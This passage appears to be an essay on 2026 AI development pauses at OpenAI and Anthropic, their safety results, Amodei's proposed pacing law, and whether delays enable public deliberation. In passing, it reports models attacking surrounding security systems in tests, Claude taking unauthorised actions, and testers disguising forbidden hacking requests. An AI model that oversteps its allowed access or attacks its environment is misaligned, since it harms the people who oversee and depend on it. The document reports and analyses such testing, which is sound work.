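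The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some results. In one test, engineers offered models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned problem. The older GPT-5.6 tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that testers had disguised in various ways, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI can't attribute all of this to the pause, since some of the alignment work started long before, but a few weeks allowed a lot of engineering.

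A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it had paused some of its own training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job. Much as at Asilomar, the halt had a condition for ending, but Anthropic wrote the condition itself and judged when its teams had met it.

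Neither company gave a public body a task. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that members of Congress were working on a bill for an "AI kill switch" in August, but they were responding to a series of security incidents, and the pauses gave them neither more information nor a date to aim for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He added that companies still had to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

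### Anthropic's waiting period

The most deliberate slowdown so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period and a training delay in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. During the 14 days, safety and security staff may use a new model, but researchers working on more capable successors may not. The delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model from November to January at the earliest. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

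Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. If a company finishes a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research for about 12% of the time, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for between half and three-quarters of the time. Companies could reduce that share by training fewer, larger models.

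According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the training delay is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Both are jobs for Anthropic's own staff. The company has moved dozens of researchers and engineers to such work, with over 100 more to follow, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. One commenter on the post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would report a fake pause. Both are guesses, but the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could find out whether the pause changed the company's plans, and a public answer would be useful.

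According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic agreed in October to let METR examine its models and practices. In November, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Legislators can use that figure in public debate. METR obtained it through access to internal data and staff, which did not require a slowdown first.

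The law that Amodei proposes would give public bodies much more to do than his company's own measures. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and rests on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers, or private ones licensed by government, would examine the models and could block both release and further internal training.
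- Every such company would have to take in embedded evaluators.
- The waiting period would become compulsory.
- A model that passed a capability threshold could go no further without matching gains in safety and security.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the CEO also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. With all five measures in force, testers would have two or three months with each new model before it helped build the next, and they could act on what they found. Neither Lotz nor Parekh mentions a role for the public. Congress could easily add one by requiring the testers to publish a summary before the waiting period ends, so that voters and legislators hear about a model while officials can still stop it.

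### A prediction from June

In late June, while Mythos was restricted and GPT-5.6 was on hold, an opponent of a pause wrote in an online discussion that the country was in effect already having one. The commenter predicted that nobody would do anything of value for AI safety during it, and that supporters of a pause would ask for outside scrutiny of the laboratories, then a halt to development, and finally a permanent halt. The commenter hoped to be proved wrong.

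The commenter's prediction about safety was wrong, but not by much. Anthropic replaced a safeguard that had failed, government testers checked two leading models, and the companies began to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. The commenter could fairly reply that the new safeguard may have prevented little, since Anthropic says other models, including its own older ones, could have found the same flaw. Some users also complained that the safeguard blocked harmless questions about biology. The later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence against the prediction, because engineers there changed how they train and monitor every advanced model.

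The forecast about what campaigners would demand was more accurate. Amodei made outside scrutiny a central demand within three months, and groups such as PauseAI had wanted a long halt to development all along. But officials lifted the restrictions within weeks and have since publicly pressed for lighter rules.

The commenter was nearly right that democratic institutions did nothing of value with the time. The administration finished a testing framework in August but has not published it. No legislature held an inquiry in response to a delay, no citizens' panel considered whether a model should be delayed, and voters learned of each delay mostly from a company's announcement or an anonymous source. Congress advanced several AI bills over the summer, but its members had begun that work before the delays, and the security incidents explain the later urgency better than the delays do.

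### How much so few cases can show

People remember these four historical cases, out of many, because something notable happened. A halt that produced neither rules nor a public dispute would be hard to find in the record, so the famous cases probably make moratoria look more productive than they are. The four also differ in many ways. On embryo research, a legislature had a long time to act and research did not halt. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons involve well over a hundred governments and require consensus, and nobody can say how they would have gone if armies had paused work on the weapons for a year.

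The AI delays of 2026 have the opposite weakness, because they are too similar. They happened within six months, in one country, under one administration, and involved two companies. If one delay in four led to real public deliberation, the chance of seeing none in four delays would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%, even if the delays were independent, which they weren't. Four failures can make it unlikely that delays usually prompt deliberation, but they can't show that delays never do.

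A bigger problem is that the delays were short. Taiwan's one-afternoon deliberative poll took about six weeks from the first experts' meeting, and neither of the delays that Washington asked for lasted half as long. Even a society eager to deliberate would have produced nothing in 19 days unless it had the staff, reading material and invitations ready. Nobody had announced the delays in advance, so no committee could plan around them. The record of 2026 is therefore compatible both with the view that people need more time and with the view that time makes no difference. It does show that engineers get a great deal done during a delay when nobody outside the companies and a few government offices has a role.

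Anthropic's training delay is the best chance so far to learn more. The delay is public and will probably end in January, though the company says it will extend it if its safety work is not good enough. The new Congress first meets on 3 January. Before training starts, its committees could ask Anthropic what standard the next model must meet and who outside the company will check.
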